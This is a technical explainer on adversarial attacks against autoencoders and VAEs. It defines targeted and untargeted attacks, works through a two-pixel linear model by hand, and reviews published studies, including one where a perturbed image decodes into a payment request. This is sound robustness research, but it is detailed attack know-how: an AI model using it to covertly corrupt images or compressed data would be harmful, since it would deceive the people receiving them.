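# Supervised and unsupervised adversarial attacks on generative models: definitions and when to use each

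## What is attacked, and the two kinds of attack defined

An adversarial attack on a generative model is a small, deliberate change to an input image that makes the model encode, reconstruct or edit that image wrongly. To a person, the changed image usually looks like the original with, at most, faint noise. There are two kinds. In a supervised attack, the attacker picks a second image and tries to make the model respond as though it had received that one. In an unsupervised attack, the attacker has no second image and tries to push the model's response as far as possible from its response to the unchanged image. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021) use these names in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* and single out anomaly detection and compression as applications where resistance to such attacks is crucial.

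### The model under attack

Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, treats a colour image as an array of height × width × 3 numbers, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes an image x and computes a latent code z, which is a much shorter list of numbers. The decoder takes z and produces an image, called the reconstruction. Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022), in *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, trained an autoencoder whose encoder turns a 28 × 28 greyscale picture of a handwritten digit (784 numbers) into a code of 64 numbers. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstructions resemble the input images. It uses ordinary images, so an autoencoder that reconstructs every ordinary image well may still fail on one that someone has altered on purpose.

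Most of the early work on these attacks concerns the variational autoencoder, or VAE. Its encoder does not output a single code. For each entry of the code it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and together these describe a Gaussian distribution over codes, written q(z|x). The model then draws a code from that distribution by adding scaled random noise to the mean:

z = μ(x) + σ(x) · noise, with the noise from a standard Gaussian.

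Training a VAE minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as q(z|x) departs from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1 in every entry). The penalty makes the model generative by keeping the codes of real images in one region, so that a code drawn at random from a standard Gaussian has a good chance of decoding into a plausible picture.

How much the randomness matters depends on β. VAEs also compress images for latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which work on latent codes instead of pixels. *Taming Sampling Perturbations with Variance Expansion Loss for Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that most of these systems set β to about one millionth, because a larger penalty spoils the reconstructions. The standard deviations then shrink to almost zero and the code is practically equal to the mean, so an attacker can ignore the sampling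 step and attack the mean.

### Measuring how far apart two codes are

To say that an attack has moved a VAE's code a long way, one needs a distance between two distributions. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the penalty in VAE training. KL[p‖q] is the average of log p(z) − log q(z) over codes z drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For two Gaussians in one dimension it has a closed form:

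KL[p‖q] = log(σ_q/σ_p) + (σ_p² + (μ_p − μ_q)²) / (2σ_q²) − ½.

For a code with many entries, a VAE's encoder treats the entries as independent, so one adds up this expression over all of them.

The KL divergence depends on the order of p and q. If p is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, then KL[p‖q] is about 0.44 and KL[q‖p] is about 1.31. Attackers who want to avoid this dependence use the symmetric KL divergence, the average of the two directions, which is 0.875 here.

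If both Gaussians have the same standard deviation σ, both directions of the KL divergence reduce to (μ_p − μ_q)² / (2σ²), which is half the squared distance between the means, measured in units of σ. An attack that uses KL therefore gives more weight to the entries where the encoder's σ is small, while an attack that uses the plain distance between means weights every entry equally.

### The reference image and the perturbation budget

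Every attack here starts from a reference image xᵣ, the original that the attacker alters. The attacker adds a perturbation e, an array of the same size as the image, and gets the adversarial image xᵣ + e. To keep the alteration small, the attacker accepts a limit on its size:

‖e‖ₚ ≤ δ.

The number δ is the perturbation budget, and ‖·‖ₚ is a norm, which measures the size of an array as a single number. The L2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, so a budget of 0.1 in that norm lets each pixel change by at most 0.1.

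Budgets in different norms are not comparable. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of a digit image by 0.1, the perturbation has size 0.1 in L-infinity and 2.8 in L2. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. The same budget can also be more visible in some pictures than in others. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues allowed up to 0.2 in L-infinity on handwritten digits but only 0.1 on photographs of faces, because the noise on the faces was plainly visible at 0.2.

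Some attackers set no hard limit on the size of the perturbation and instead add it to the objective as a penalty, with a weight to tune. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021) write attacks on image generators this way in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*. This works, but attacks on two models can end up with perturbations of different sizes, which makes it hard to tell which model is easier to attack. A hard limit avoids this problem.

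### The two definitions

The 2022 paper by Kuzina and colleagues puts both kinds of attack into one general form. Let f be whatever part of the model the attacker has access to and wants to disturb: the encoder, say, or the encoder and decoder together. Let D be a measure of dissimilarity between two outputs of f. The unsupervised attack looks for the perturbation that solves

maximise D[ f(xᵣ + e), f(xᵣ) ] over all e with ‖e‖ₚ ≤ δ.

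The supervised attack needs a further image, the target xₜ, and looks for the perturbation that solves

minimise D[ f(xᵣ + e), f(xₜ) ] over all e with ‖e‖ₚ ≤ δ.

Both attacks need a reference image, xᵣ, although the common description of the supervised attack as the one that "has an image to aim at" can suggest that the unsupervised attack needs none. The unsupervised attack uses xᵣ both as its starting image and as the point to move away from. The supervised attack uses xᵣ only as its starting image, and its objective does not include f(xᵣ), the model's normal response to the reference.

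The values of f(xᵣ + e), for all perturbations e within the budget, form a region around f(xᵣ). In an unsupervised attack, the attacker looks for the point in that region farthest from f(xᵣ), while in a supervised attack, the attacker looks for the point nearest to f(xₜ). Usually f(xₜ) lies outside the region, but if it lies inside, the attacker can match it exactly.

If an attacker solves both problems exactly, with the same f, D and budget, the supervised attack can never move the response farther from f(xᵣ) than the unsupervised attack does, because the supervised solution is one of the candidates over which the unsupervised attack maximizes. A failed supervised attack therefore rules out one target response but gives little information about whether others can be reached.

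### Solving them in practice

Neither problem can be solved with a formula when the model is a neural network, so attackers search for a solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker starts from some perturbation e and computes the gradient of D with respect to e, which is the direction in which a small change of e raises D fastest. The unsupervised attack takes a step along the gradient and the supervised attack takes a step against it, though the method is called "descent" in both cases. If the step takes e over the budget, the attacker projects it back. In L-infinity, this means clipping every entry to the range from −δ to δ. In L2, it means shrinking the whole array until its length is δ. The attacker then repeats the process from the new e.

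In the unsupervised attack, the two responses are identical at e = 0, so D is at its minimum of zero. The gradient of any smooth D is therefore zero there, and the search cannot move from that point. Starting from random noise avoids this problem. The supervised attack can start at e = 0 because its gradient there normally gives a useful direction.

Different random starts can lead to different adversarial images, so attackers use restarts, which repeat the attack from new random perturbations. In 2022, Kuzina and colleagues ran 50 steps from each of ten random starts for every reference image. Even with restarts, PGD finds a good perturbation but not provably the best one. The damage that an unsupervised attack achieves is therefore a lower bound on the damage possible within the budget, and the distance to the target that a supervised attack achieves is an upper bound on the smallest distance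 possible.

To run PGD, the attacker must also be able to compute gradients through f, which usually requires the network's parameters. If f is the encoder alone, the attacker needs only the encoder.

### What to compare is a separate choice from whether there is a target

The general form does not specify f, D or the norm, and the choices differ between papers. Kuzina and colleagues (2022) group earlier attacks on VAEs as follows.

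| Attack | f, the output compared | D | Norm of the budget | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent space attack | Encoder's distribution q(z\|x) | KL divergence | L2 | Supervised |
| Unsupervised encoder attack | Encoder's distribution q(z\|x) | Symmetric KL divergence | L2 | Unsupervised |
| Targeted output attack | Reconstruction from a sampled code | Squared L2 distance | L2 | Supervised |
| Maximum damage attack | Reconstruction from a sampled code | Squared L2 distance | L2 | Unsupervised |
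| PGD attack (only for training a VAE) | Encoder's distribution q(z\|x) | Wasserstein distance, another distance between distributions | L-infinity | Unsupervised |
| Adversarial accuracy | Output of a classifier that reads the latent code | Cross-entropy, a standard classification loss | L-infinity | Unsupervised |

The targeted output attack and the maximum damage attack differ only in the last column, because only the first has a target. Both compare reconstructions by squared distance within an L2 budget. An attacker can also keep the type and change f. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) does this for attacks without a target, defining one version that maximises the change in the reconstruction and another that maximises the change in the latent code, under the same budget. A latent-space attack has an objective that compares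 codes, while an output-space attack has one that compares reconstructions or other final outputs. Both can be supervised or unsupervised.

Neither type of attack requires a particular D, and the choice varies between papers. In 2021, Kuzina and colleagues used the symmetric KL for the supervised attack and a linear approximation to the squared distance between means for the unsupervised one. A year later they used the symmetric KL for an unsupervised attack.

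In their 2022 paper, Kuzina and colleagues compared four choices of D: the distance between the means, the KL divergence in each direction, and the symmetric KL divergence. They tested each one with and without a target on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. They scored the attacks by how much the reconstructions changed and by how often a classifier on the latent codes kept its prediction. No choice was consistently better than the others. This is decent evidence that the choice of D matters little for VAEs of this size, but the paper did not test large image models.

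The choice of f matters more because it determines what counts as damage. A decoder may turn two distant codes into similar images, so a latent-space attack can succeed by its own measure while leaving the reconstruction largely intact. An output-space attack measures the change in the image directly, but it requires access to the decoder and gradients computed through both networks.

Some objectives need rearranging to fit the general form. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacks detectors that judge whether an image is AI-generated by how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. One of its two attacks is the latent-space attack without a target, as defined above. The other maximises the distance between the altered image and that image's own reconstruction. This objective has no explicit term for the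 reference's response, but it fits the general form if f(x) is the reconstruction error of x and D is the plain difference between two errors. It is then an unsupervised attack in which f(xᵣ) is a constant that the attacker can drop.

### When the attacker alters the code instead of the image

The same two definitions apply when the attacker can alter the latent code but not the image. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* (Lu and Chen, 2023) considers a communication system with the encoder at the transmitter and the decoder at the receiver, where someone interferes with the code in transit. Here f is the decoder, the original code z₀ replaces the reference image, and the budget limits how far the altered code may lie from z₀. Without a target, the attacker maximises the distance between the pictures decoded from the altered code and from z₀. With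 a target, the attacker minimises the distance between the picture decoded from the altered code and a chosen picture, for which Lu and Chen use an entirely black one. Sun and colleagues call an altered code a "latent adversarial example" to distinguish it from an altered image.

### The trouble with the word "supervised"

The most common synonyms are "targeted" for supervised and "untargeted" for unsupervised, and the terms are interchangeable. "Supervised" can be ambiguous, because in most of machine learning it means "using labels", such as the class names attached to training images, and some work on attacks uses it in that older sense.

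The clearest case is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026). It studies tokenizers, encoders that turn an image into a sequence of entries from a fixed codebook, which other models then use for tasks such as classification or captioning. The paper calls an attack unsupervised if it disturbs only the tokenizer, and supervised if it attacks the whole system and uses information about the task, such as the correct label. Whether the attacker has a target is a separate question, so the paper uses the terms "unsupervised targeted" and "supervised targeted". The two meanings classify some attacks the same way and others differently.

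| What the attacker does | If "supervised" means having a target | If "supervised" means using task labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the code away from the reference's code | Unsupervised | Unsupervised |
| Raises the loss of a downstream classifier | Unsupervised | Supervised |
| Matches the code of a target image | Supervised | Unsupervised |
| Forces a chosen class or caption | Supervised | Supervised |

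The two middle rows are easy to misread. The 2022 table lists an attack that raises a classifier's loss as "adversarial accuracy", with the type "unsupervised", because the attack has no specific target. Bhagwatkar and colleagues call the same sort of attack supervised. They use "unsupervised" for an attack that matches a target image's embeddings, the continuous vectors from which the tokenizer picks its codebook entries, though this attack is clearly supervised under the 2022 definitions. The last row stretches those definitions slightly, since the attacker specifies the desired output directly instead of computing it from a target image.

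Both usages are valid, but mixing them makes results hard to interpret. From here on, "supervised" and "unsupervised" refer only to whether an attack has a target. An attack that uses the labels or loss of a downstream task is a label-based attack, even if its paper uses another term, and it may or may not have a target. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same distinction with the terms "task-specific" and "task-agnostic". Task-agnostic attacks disturb a model's features without using information about how those features will be used.

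"Target image" sometimes means the image under attack. The 2026 work on AI-image detectors uses it this way, for what this report calls the reference image. "Latent space" in the title of Lu and Chen's paper refers to where the attacker makes the change, but in this report a latent-space attack changes the image and only compares the codes.

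## Both attacks solved by hand on a small linear model

If the encoder is linear and the image has two pixels, we can solve both attacks exactly by hand. Suppose the encoder multiplies the first pixel by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The code of an image x is then Jx, where J is the diagonal matrix diag(3, 1). The reference image is (0, 0), where zero stands for mid-grey, so a perturbation can make a pixel lighter or darker. The budget limits the perturbation's L2 norm to at most 1, and D is the Euclidean distance between two codes.

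The code of the reference is also (0, 0), so the code of the altered image is Je = (3e₁, e₂). The permitted perturbations fill a disc of radius 1, and the encoder stretches this disc into an ellipse that extends 3 units from the centre along one axis and 1 unit along the other. Both attacks are searches over this ellipse.

### The unsupervised attack

The attacker wants the point on the ellipse farthest from the centre. The squared distance is 9e₁² + e₂². At the edge of the budget, e₂² = 1 − e₁², so the squared distance becomes 1 + 8e₁², which is largest when e₁ is 1 or −1. The best perturbation is therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and either one moves the code by 3. The sign doesn't matter, because opposite perturbations always move a linear encoder's code equally far.

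The same reasoning works for any linear encoder. The squared shift is eᵀJᵀJe. At its maximum, the gradient must point along e, since otherwise the attacker could increase the shift by rotating e without changing its length. So JᵀJe = λe, which makes e an eigenvector of JᵀJ, and the best choice is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. This is the top singular vector of J, and the square root of its eigenvalue is the top singular value. Here JᵀJ = diag(9, 1), so the top singular value is 3, and a budget of δ allows a shift of at most 3δ.

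A neural network is not linear, but for a small perturbation e, f(xᵣ + e) is close to f(xᵣ) + Je, where J is now the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every code entry with respect to every pixel. Kuzina and colleagues used this approximation in their 2021 unsupervised attack so that they had to compute J only once per reference image. They ran the attack from six random starts and got different adversarial images. The linearized problem has only two exact solutions unless the top singular values are tied, so the variety probably came from near-ties or from searches that stopped early.

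Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, extended the solution to VAEs. They average over the sampling noise and get the matrix

J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ is the Jacobian of the means and J_σ that of the standard deviations. The best small perturbation follows the top eigenvector of this sum. The extra term can change the answer. If the means respond as diag(3, 1) and the standard deviations as diag(0, 3), the sum is diag(9, 10), and the attacker should change the second pixel instead of the first.

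Khan and Storkey tried a single step along the top eigenvector on VAEs trained on digits, clothing and faces. The altered images looked like the originals, but their reconstructions were very different. The linear solution can therefore produce an effective attack, though these results don't show that it is the best one at the step sizes they used. They also trained VAEs on the digits and on the clothing with 50 values of β between 0.01 and 10, and the largest eigenvalue fell as β rose.

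For a large network, J is too big to store. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, estimated that one Jacobian they needed, for a batch of 64 images, would take about 30 terabytes. They used the power method, which needs only products of J and Jᵀ with a vector. It multiplies a starting vector by JᵀJ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. In the two-pixel model, starting from (0.6, 0.8), one round gives about (0.989, 0.147), and the shift rises from 1.97 to 2.97. Each round shrinks the second entry ninefold relative to the first, because the ratio of the eigenvalues of JᵀJ is 9. With singular values of 3 and 2.9, the ratio would be only 1.07, and the method would need many rounds.

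This may explain why researchers disagree about how many rounds are enough. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers against such perturbations and found that one round was enough for good accuracy. But *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports that one round does not generally approximate the top singular vector well enough to protect a network against iterative attacks. A rough direction can help in training even if it is a poor estimate of the worst case.

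The singular-vector solution also depends on the budget being L2. With an L-infinity budget of 1, the disc becomes a square, and the best perturbations are its four corners, (±1, ±1), each giving a shift of √10, or about 3.16. For any linear encoder, some corner of the allowed region is optimal, but for a 784-pixel digit image that region has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, too many to check. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests approximating the answer with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation.

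### The supervised attack

Now the attacker looks for the point on the ellipse nearest to a target code t. The table gives the solution for four targets. The text below explains the last column.

| Target image | Target code | Distance at the start | Best perturbation | Code reached | Remaining distance | Starting distance − 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
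| (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (2, 0) | (6, 0) | 6 | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 10 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 9 | 7 |

Every row uses the same encoder, reference and budget, yet the remaining distance ranges from 0 to 9. The encoder would seem defenceless to someone who tested only (3, 0) and robust to someone who tested only (0, 10).

The choice of target can reverse which of two models looks more robust. Suppose a second encoder multiplies both pixels by 2. With (0, 2) as the target image, the attack ends at a distance of 1 on the original encoder and 2 on the new one, so the new one looks more robust. With (2, 0) as the target image, the distances are 3 and 2, so the original looks more robust. The unsupervised attack gives one figure for each encoder, 3 for the original and 2 for the new one.

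The targets in the table lie on the axes, so the best perturbation changes one pixel only. For a target such as (3, 1), an exact match would need the perturbation (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and exceeds the budget. The attacker then has to solve

(JᵀJ + λI)e = Jᵀt,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is the number that makes the length of e exactly 1. Here λ is about 1.16 and e is about (0.89, 0.46), which leaves a distance of 0.64. The attacker spends most of the budget on the first pixel, where each unit of change moves the code three times as far.

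In a linear model, the supervised attack is also easier to find. The squared distance to the target is a convex function and the disc is a convex set, so gradient descent with suitable steps cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The unsupervised attack maximises a convex function, which can have several peaks, as it does here at (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

### What one attack says about the other

Let M be the largest shift in the response that any permitted perturbation can cause, which is 3 here. The shift caused by a supervised attack within the budget, measured from the reference's response, is therefore a lower bound on M, even if the attack failed to reach its target or stopped early. The supervised attacks in the table cause shifts of 3, 1, 3 and 1, so two of them happen to reach M and the other two reach only a third of it.

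To use it, one must record the distance from the reference as well as the distance to the target. Kuzina and colleagues (2021) recorded the distance from the reference for both kinds of attack, but combined the values over all adversarial images. The largest value for each reference image gives a stronger bound on the worst case than an average over easy and hard targets.

A relation in the other direction needs D to be a metric, a distance that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality: going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Applied to the three responses, this gives

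D[f(xᵣ), f(xₜ)] ≤ D[f(xᵣ), f(xᵣ + e)] + D[f(xᵣ + e), f(xₜ)].

The first term on the right is at most M. The remaining distance to the target is therefore at least the starting distance minus M, so no perturbation can exactly match a target that starts farther away than M. The last column of the table lists this bound, which is exact for (6, 0), where the target lies in the encoder's most sensitive direction. For (0, 10), the bound is 7, while the true remaining distance is 9.

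A large M means that an attacker can push the response far from normal, but not that the attacker can choose where it ends up. The target (0, 2) is only 2 units from the normal response, well within M = 3, but the attacker cannot get closer to it than 1 unit. This is because M measures the change in the most sensitive direction, and the target lies in the other one.

The KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, and neither does its symmetric version. For three Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence between neighbours is 0.5 in either direction, but the divergence between the outer two is 2, more than 0.5 + 0.5. The same Gaussians arise in a one-pixel VAE whose mean equals the pixel and whose standard deviation is always 1. With a reference of 0, a target of 2 and a budget of 1, M is 0.5 and the starting divergence is 2. If the triangle inequality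 held, the remaining divergence would be at least 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, but the attacker can reduce it to 0.5 by moving the mean to 1.

Squared L2 distance also violates the triangle inequality, but its square root satisfies it. For distributions, total variation distance is an option. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Kuzina and colleagues noted in 2022 that it satisfies the triangle inequality, and they used its upper bound, the square root of half the KL divergence. In the one-pixel VAE, this bound limits the total variation shift to 0.5. The distance to the target starts at 0.68, so at least 0.18 must remain, which is consistent with the true value of 0.38. The lower bound on M holds for any D, even one that violates the triangle inequality.

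### Where the search can start

In the two-pixel model, the squared shift has gradient (18e₁, 2e₂), which is zero at the unchanged image, as is the gradient of any smooth D. Using the unsquared distance doesn't help, because it has a kink at that point and so has no gradient there. Miyato and colleagues met the same problem with a KL objective and started the power method from a random direction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes a training method for classifiers whose inner step is an unsupervised attack started from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001.

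Very little noise is enough. Suppose the attacker starts at (0.001, 0.001) and moves by 0.1 times the gradient at each step. Each step multiplies the first entry by 2.8 and the second by 1.2. After seven steps the perturbation is about (1.35, 0.004), and projecting it back to the budget gives almost exactly (1, 0). The same steps lead from (−0.001, 0.001) to (−1, 0), so the sign of the first entry decides which solution the attacker finds. Random noise almost never has an entry of exactly zero, but if the attacker started at (0, 0.001), the first entry would stay at zero and the attack would lead to (0, 1), with a shift of only 1.

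For the supervised attack, the gradient of the squared distance at the unchanged image is −2Jᵀt. With the target (0, 2), this is (0, −4), so a step against it raises the second pixel. The gradient is zero only if the target's code equals the reference's, or if small changes to the reference image do not move its code along the difference between the two. The second case can occur in a neural network, for instance if the codes differ only in an entry that stays constant near the reference.

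### Replacing the budget by a penalty

If a penalty on the size of the perturbation replaces the hard limit, the unsupervised attacker in the two-pixel model maximises

‖Je‖² − λ‖e‖² = (9 − λ)e₁² + (1 − λ)e₂².

If λ is below 9, the objective grows without limit as e₁ grows, so the problem has no solution. If λ is above 9, the best perturbation is zero. If λ is exactly 9, every perturbation of the form (e₁, 0) scores the same as zero. No value of λ therefore makes a perturbation of moderate size the unique best choice. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) also attributes the failure of its untargeted latent-space attack to an unbounded objective.

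The best perturbation can be infinite because the gain and the penalty grow at the same rate. If the attacker instead subtracts λ‖e‖² from the unsquared distance ‖Je‖, the penalty eventually exceeds the gain, and λ = 1.5 gives exactly the perturbations (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Limits on pixel values also keep the perturbation finite, but an attack that stops only at those limits may visibly damage the image.

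The supervised attack with a penalty minimises ‖Je − t‖² + λ‖e‖², which always has a solution because neither term can be negative. With λ = 1, the resulting perturbation has length 1 for the target (0, 2), 1.8 for (6, 0) and 5 for (0, 10), so a fair comparison between targets would need a different λ for each.

### Adding a decoder

We add a decoder that multiplies the first code entry by 0.1 and the second by 2. The autoencoder's Jacobian is the product of the decoder's and encoder's Jacobians, which is diag(0.3, 2) here. The two unsupervised attacks now perturb different pixels.

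| Unsupervised attack | Perturbation | Change in the code | Change in the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-space | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| Output-space | (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 1 | 2 |

The latent-space attack changes the code as much as possible but does less than a sixth of the maximum possible damage to the picture. Multiplying the encoder's largest stretch by the decoder's gives 3 × 2 = 6, three times the true maximum, because the two networks are most sensitive in different directions.

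Supervised attacks have the same problem. Measured between codes, the attack aimed at the target (0, 2) ends 1 away from its target, and the attack aimed at (6, 0) ends 3 away. After decoding, these distances become 2 and 0.3, so the attack with the closer code produces the less accurate picture. The pictures are guaranteed to match only if the codes match exactly.

Latent distances also have arbitrary units. Doubling every code and having the decoder halve it leaves every reconstruction unchanged but doubles every latent shift, which matters when comparing latent shifts across models. Khan and Storkey's method can include the decoder by measuring the distance between codes by how much the decoder's output changes. In the example, this replaces diag(9, 1) with diag(0.09, 4) and gives the output-space solution.

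Khrulkov and Oseledets found a similar mismatch in classifiers. They built perturbations to disturb one chosen layer and then checked how often the final prediction changed. In one network, a perturbation built for a layer with a top singular value of 785 changed 60% of predictions, while one built for a layer with a value of 3,064 changed 52%. Layers have different units, so the exact figures are only a rough comparison, but disturbing a layer more strongly did not guarantee a larger effect on the output.

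The example exaggerates the effect of a perturbation. A linear autoencoder that reconstructed every two-pixel image perfectly would have diag(1, 1) as its overall Jacobian, so a perturbation of size 1 would change the output by 1, whichever attack produced it. Real autoencoders compress, so they cannot reproduce every possible image, and they are trained only on ordinary ones. Perturbations in directions that the training images do not cover can therefore still change the output a lot.

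### What carries over to neural networks

The singular-vector solution carries over to a nonlinear model only for small budgets, where the linear approximation is good. There is some evidence that it remains useful for larger budgets. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* reports that attacks found by iterative search align strongly with the dominant singular vectors of the network's Jacobian. However, the two signs are no longer equivalent. If the first code entry is 3e₁ + 0.5e₁² instead of 3e₁, the Jacobian at the reference is unchanged, but (1, 0) moves the code by 3.5 and (−1, 0) by only 2.5. Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, therefore try both signs and keep the more damaging one.

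Both perturbations are local optima, so gradient ascent that starts on the negative side stays there and returns 2.5. With a neural network, the supervised attack can also get stuck at a local optimum, because its objective is no longer convex.

The lower bound on M does not depend on linearity, so it holds for any network and any perturbation within the budget. The triangle inequality also holds for any network, but subtracting M from the starting distance is valid only if the value used is at least the true M. An attack gives only a lower bound on M, so proving a target unreachable requires a certified upper bound. In the curved example, using 2.5 for M would imply that the perturbed code can get no closer than 0.7 to the target code (3.2, 0), but the perturbation (0.92, 0) reaches it.

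That supervised attack also moves the code by 3.2, more than the supposed maximum of 2.5, so the unsupervised attack cannot have found the worst case. Anyone who runs both kinds of attack on the same model, with the same f, D and budget, can make this check with almost no extra work.

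## Making a compressed image decode as a chosen image, 2016 to 2018

In 2017, Kos and colleagues described a practical reason to attack a generative model. In their example, two people share a VAE to save bandwidth when they exchange pictures. The sender encodes each picture and transmits only the latent code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot alter the data in transit, so the attacker adds a small perturbation to a picture of a kitten and puts it on a web page. The sender likes the picture, encodes it and sends the code. The receiver's decoder turns that code into a different picture, such as an image of a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account.

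The sender and the receiver can also be the same person, who compresses pictures for storage and opens them later. A surveillance system that compresses its video before analysing it would have this weakness too.

The attacker needs the receiver to see the payment request, so the attack has to be supervised. The picture of the kitten is the reference image and the payment request is the target image. An unsupervised attack would ruin the picture of the kitten, and the receiver would probably ask for it again.

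The model must also be able to output the target image, which Kos and colleagues state as an assumption. A VAE trained only on animals probably has no code that decodes into legible text, in which case no perturbation could make it output the payment request.

### Matching the latent code

The method came from work on classifiers. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, altered one photograph until a classifier's internal representation of it resembled that of a second photograph. No pixel could change by more than 10 of 255 brightness levels. Across 100 random pairs, the classifier assigned 95 of the altered images to the second photograph's class and none to the original class.

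Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to autoencoders. Their attack solves

minimise Δ(z_a, z_t) + C‖e‖ over all e that keep xᵣ + e within the valid pixel range,

where z_a and z_t are the latent representations of the altered image and the target image. For VAEs, Δ is the KL divergence between the two distributions over codes. For ordinary autoencoders it is the L2 distance between the two codes. The weight C sets the price of distorting the input. They considered a hard limit like the one Sabour and colleagues used, but found that it left the reconstructions too far from the target.

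An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, so an attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes it. A reconstruction has no such threshold. Tabacof and colleagues therefore ran the attack with 100 values of C, from about one millionth to about one million, on each of 25 random pairs of images. They used handwritten digits and photographs of street numbers, and plotted two quantities for every run:

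- The input distortion, which is 0 for the unchanged image and 1 for a change as large as the difference between the reference and the target.
- The distance from the reconstruction to the target, which is 1 for the reference's normal reconstruction and 0 for the target's own reconstruction.

The reconstruction moved towards the target almost linearly as the distortion of the input increased. Perturbations of the size that fools a classifier barely changed the reconstruction. The curves flattened where the altered image's code practically equalled the target's, well before the distortion reached 1. By this measure, VAEs were slightly harder to attack than ordinary autoencoders, and digits were much harder to attack than street numbers. With some hand-tuning of C, the attack could produce an image that still resembled the reference but decoded into something close to the target.

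Tabacof and colleagues had hoped to find a point where a little more distortion would suddenly bring the reconstruction most of the way to the target. A late, sudden drop in the distance to the target would have been a sign of strongly nonlinear behaviour, because a linear model cannot produce one. In the two-pixel model with the target code (3, 0), a budget of δ leaves a distance of 3 − 3δ, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at δ = 1. For other targets the distance can fall along a curve, but each extra unit of budget then reduces it by less than the one before.

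Classifiers do seem to show such a drop. When Tabacof and colleagues attacked classifiers, the probability of the wrong class jumped from near 0 to near 1 over a short range of distortion, but the raw scores that are converted into probabilities rose in a straight line. Suppose there are two classes and the gap between their scores rises from −4 to 4 in four equal steps. The probability of the wrong class then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%, so the two middle steps account for most of the change. They concluded that this conversion into probabilities helps make classifiers easier to fool.

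They also tried an output-space attack, which minimised the distance between the reconstruction and the target picture, but it only blurred the reconstruction. A blur can lower the average pixel distance to the target without adding any of the target's shapes, so the search may have stopped at a blurry local optimum.

### Three objectives and two success rates

Kos and colleagues compared three objectives, each with a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Most of their results are for the VAE-GAN because its reconstructions are sharper. A VAE-GAN is a VAE trained alongside a second network that scores how real pictures look.

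For the classifier objective, the attacker trains a new classifier on the latent codes and perturbs the reference image until the classifier assigns it the chosen class. This is a label-based attack, with a target class but no target image. The VAE-loss objective is an output-space attack that uses the VAE's training loss but replaces the input image in the reconstruction term with the target's reconstruction. The latent objective minimises the L2 distance between the latent codes of the altered image and the target.

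| Objective | Seconds per 1,000 digits | Seconds per 1,000 street numbers | Mean L2 perturbation, digits | Mean L2 perturbation, street numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 277 | 274 | 3.36 | 1.77 |
| VAE loss | 734 | 895 | 3.68 | 2.36 |
| Latent | 236 | 242 | 2.96 | 2.80 |

The VAE-loss attack takes three to four times as long as the latent attack because it has to run the decoder at every step.

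Kos and colleagues used the classifier to score thousands of attacks automatically. They decoded the altered image's code, encoded the resulting picture again and classified that second code. They didn't rely on the first code because an attack can make the classifier mislabel it without changing the picture the decoder produces. This gave two success rates, one counting every reconstruction whose class differs from the reference's true class and the other counting only reconstructions of the chosen class.

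The two rates can be very different. When the classifier objective had 4 as its chosen class, the reconstructions of every 7, 8 and 9 changed class, so the first rate was 100%, but none became a 4, so the second rate was 0%. Most looked like a 5. The classifier had labeled every altered image a 4, but it is sometimes confident about codes unlike any in its training data, and the decoder cannot turn such codes into a plausible digit. With the same target, the latent attack produced a 4 in 76% to 98% of cases, depending on the starting digit.

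Only the second rate matters in the kitten scenario, because an attacker who wants to deliver a message has no use for a wrong picture. The first rate is closer to a measure of unsupervised success, which supervised attacks tend to understate.

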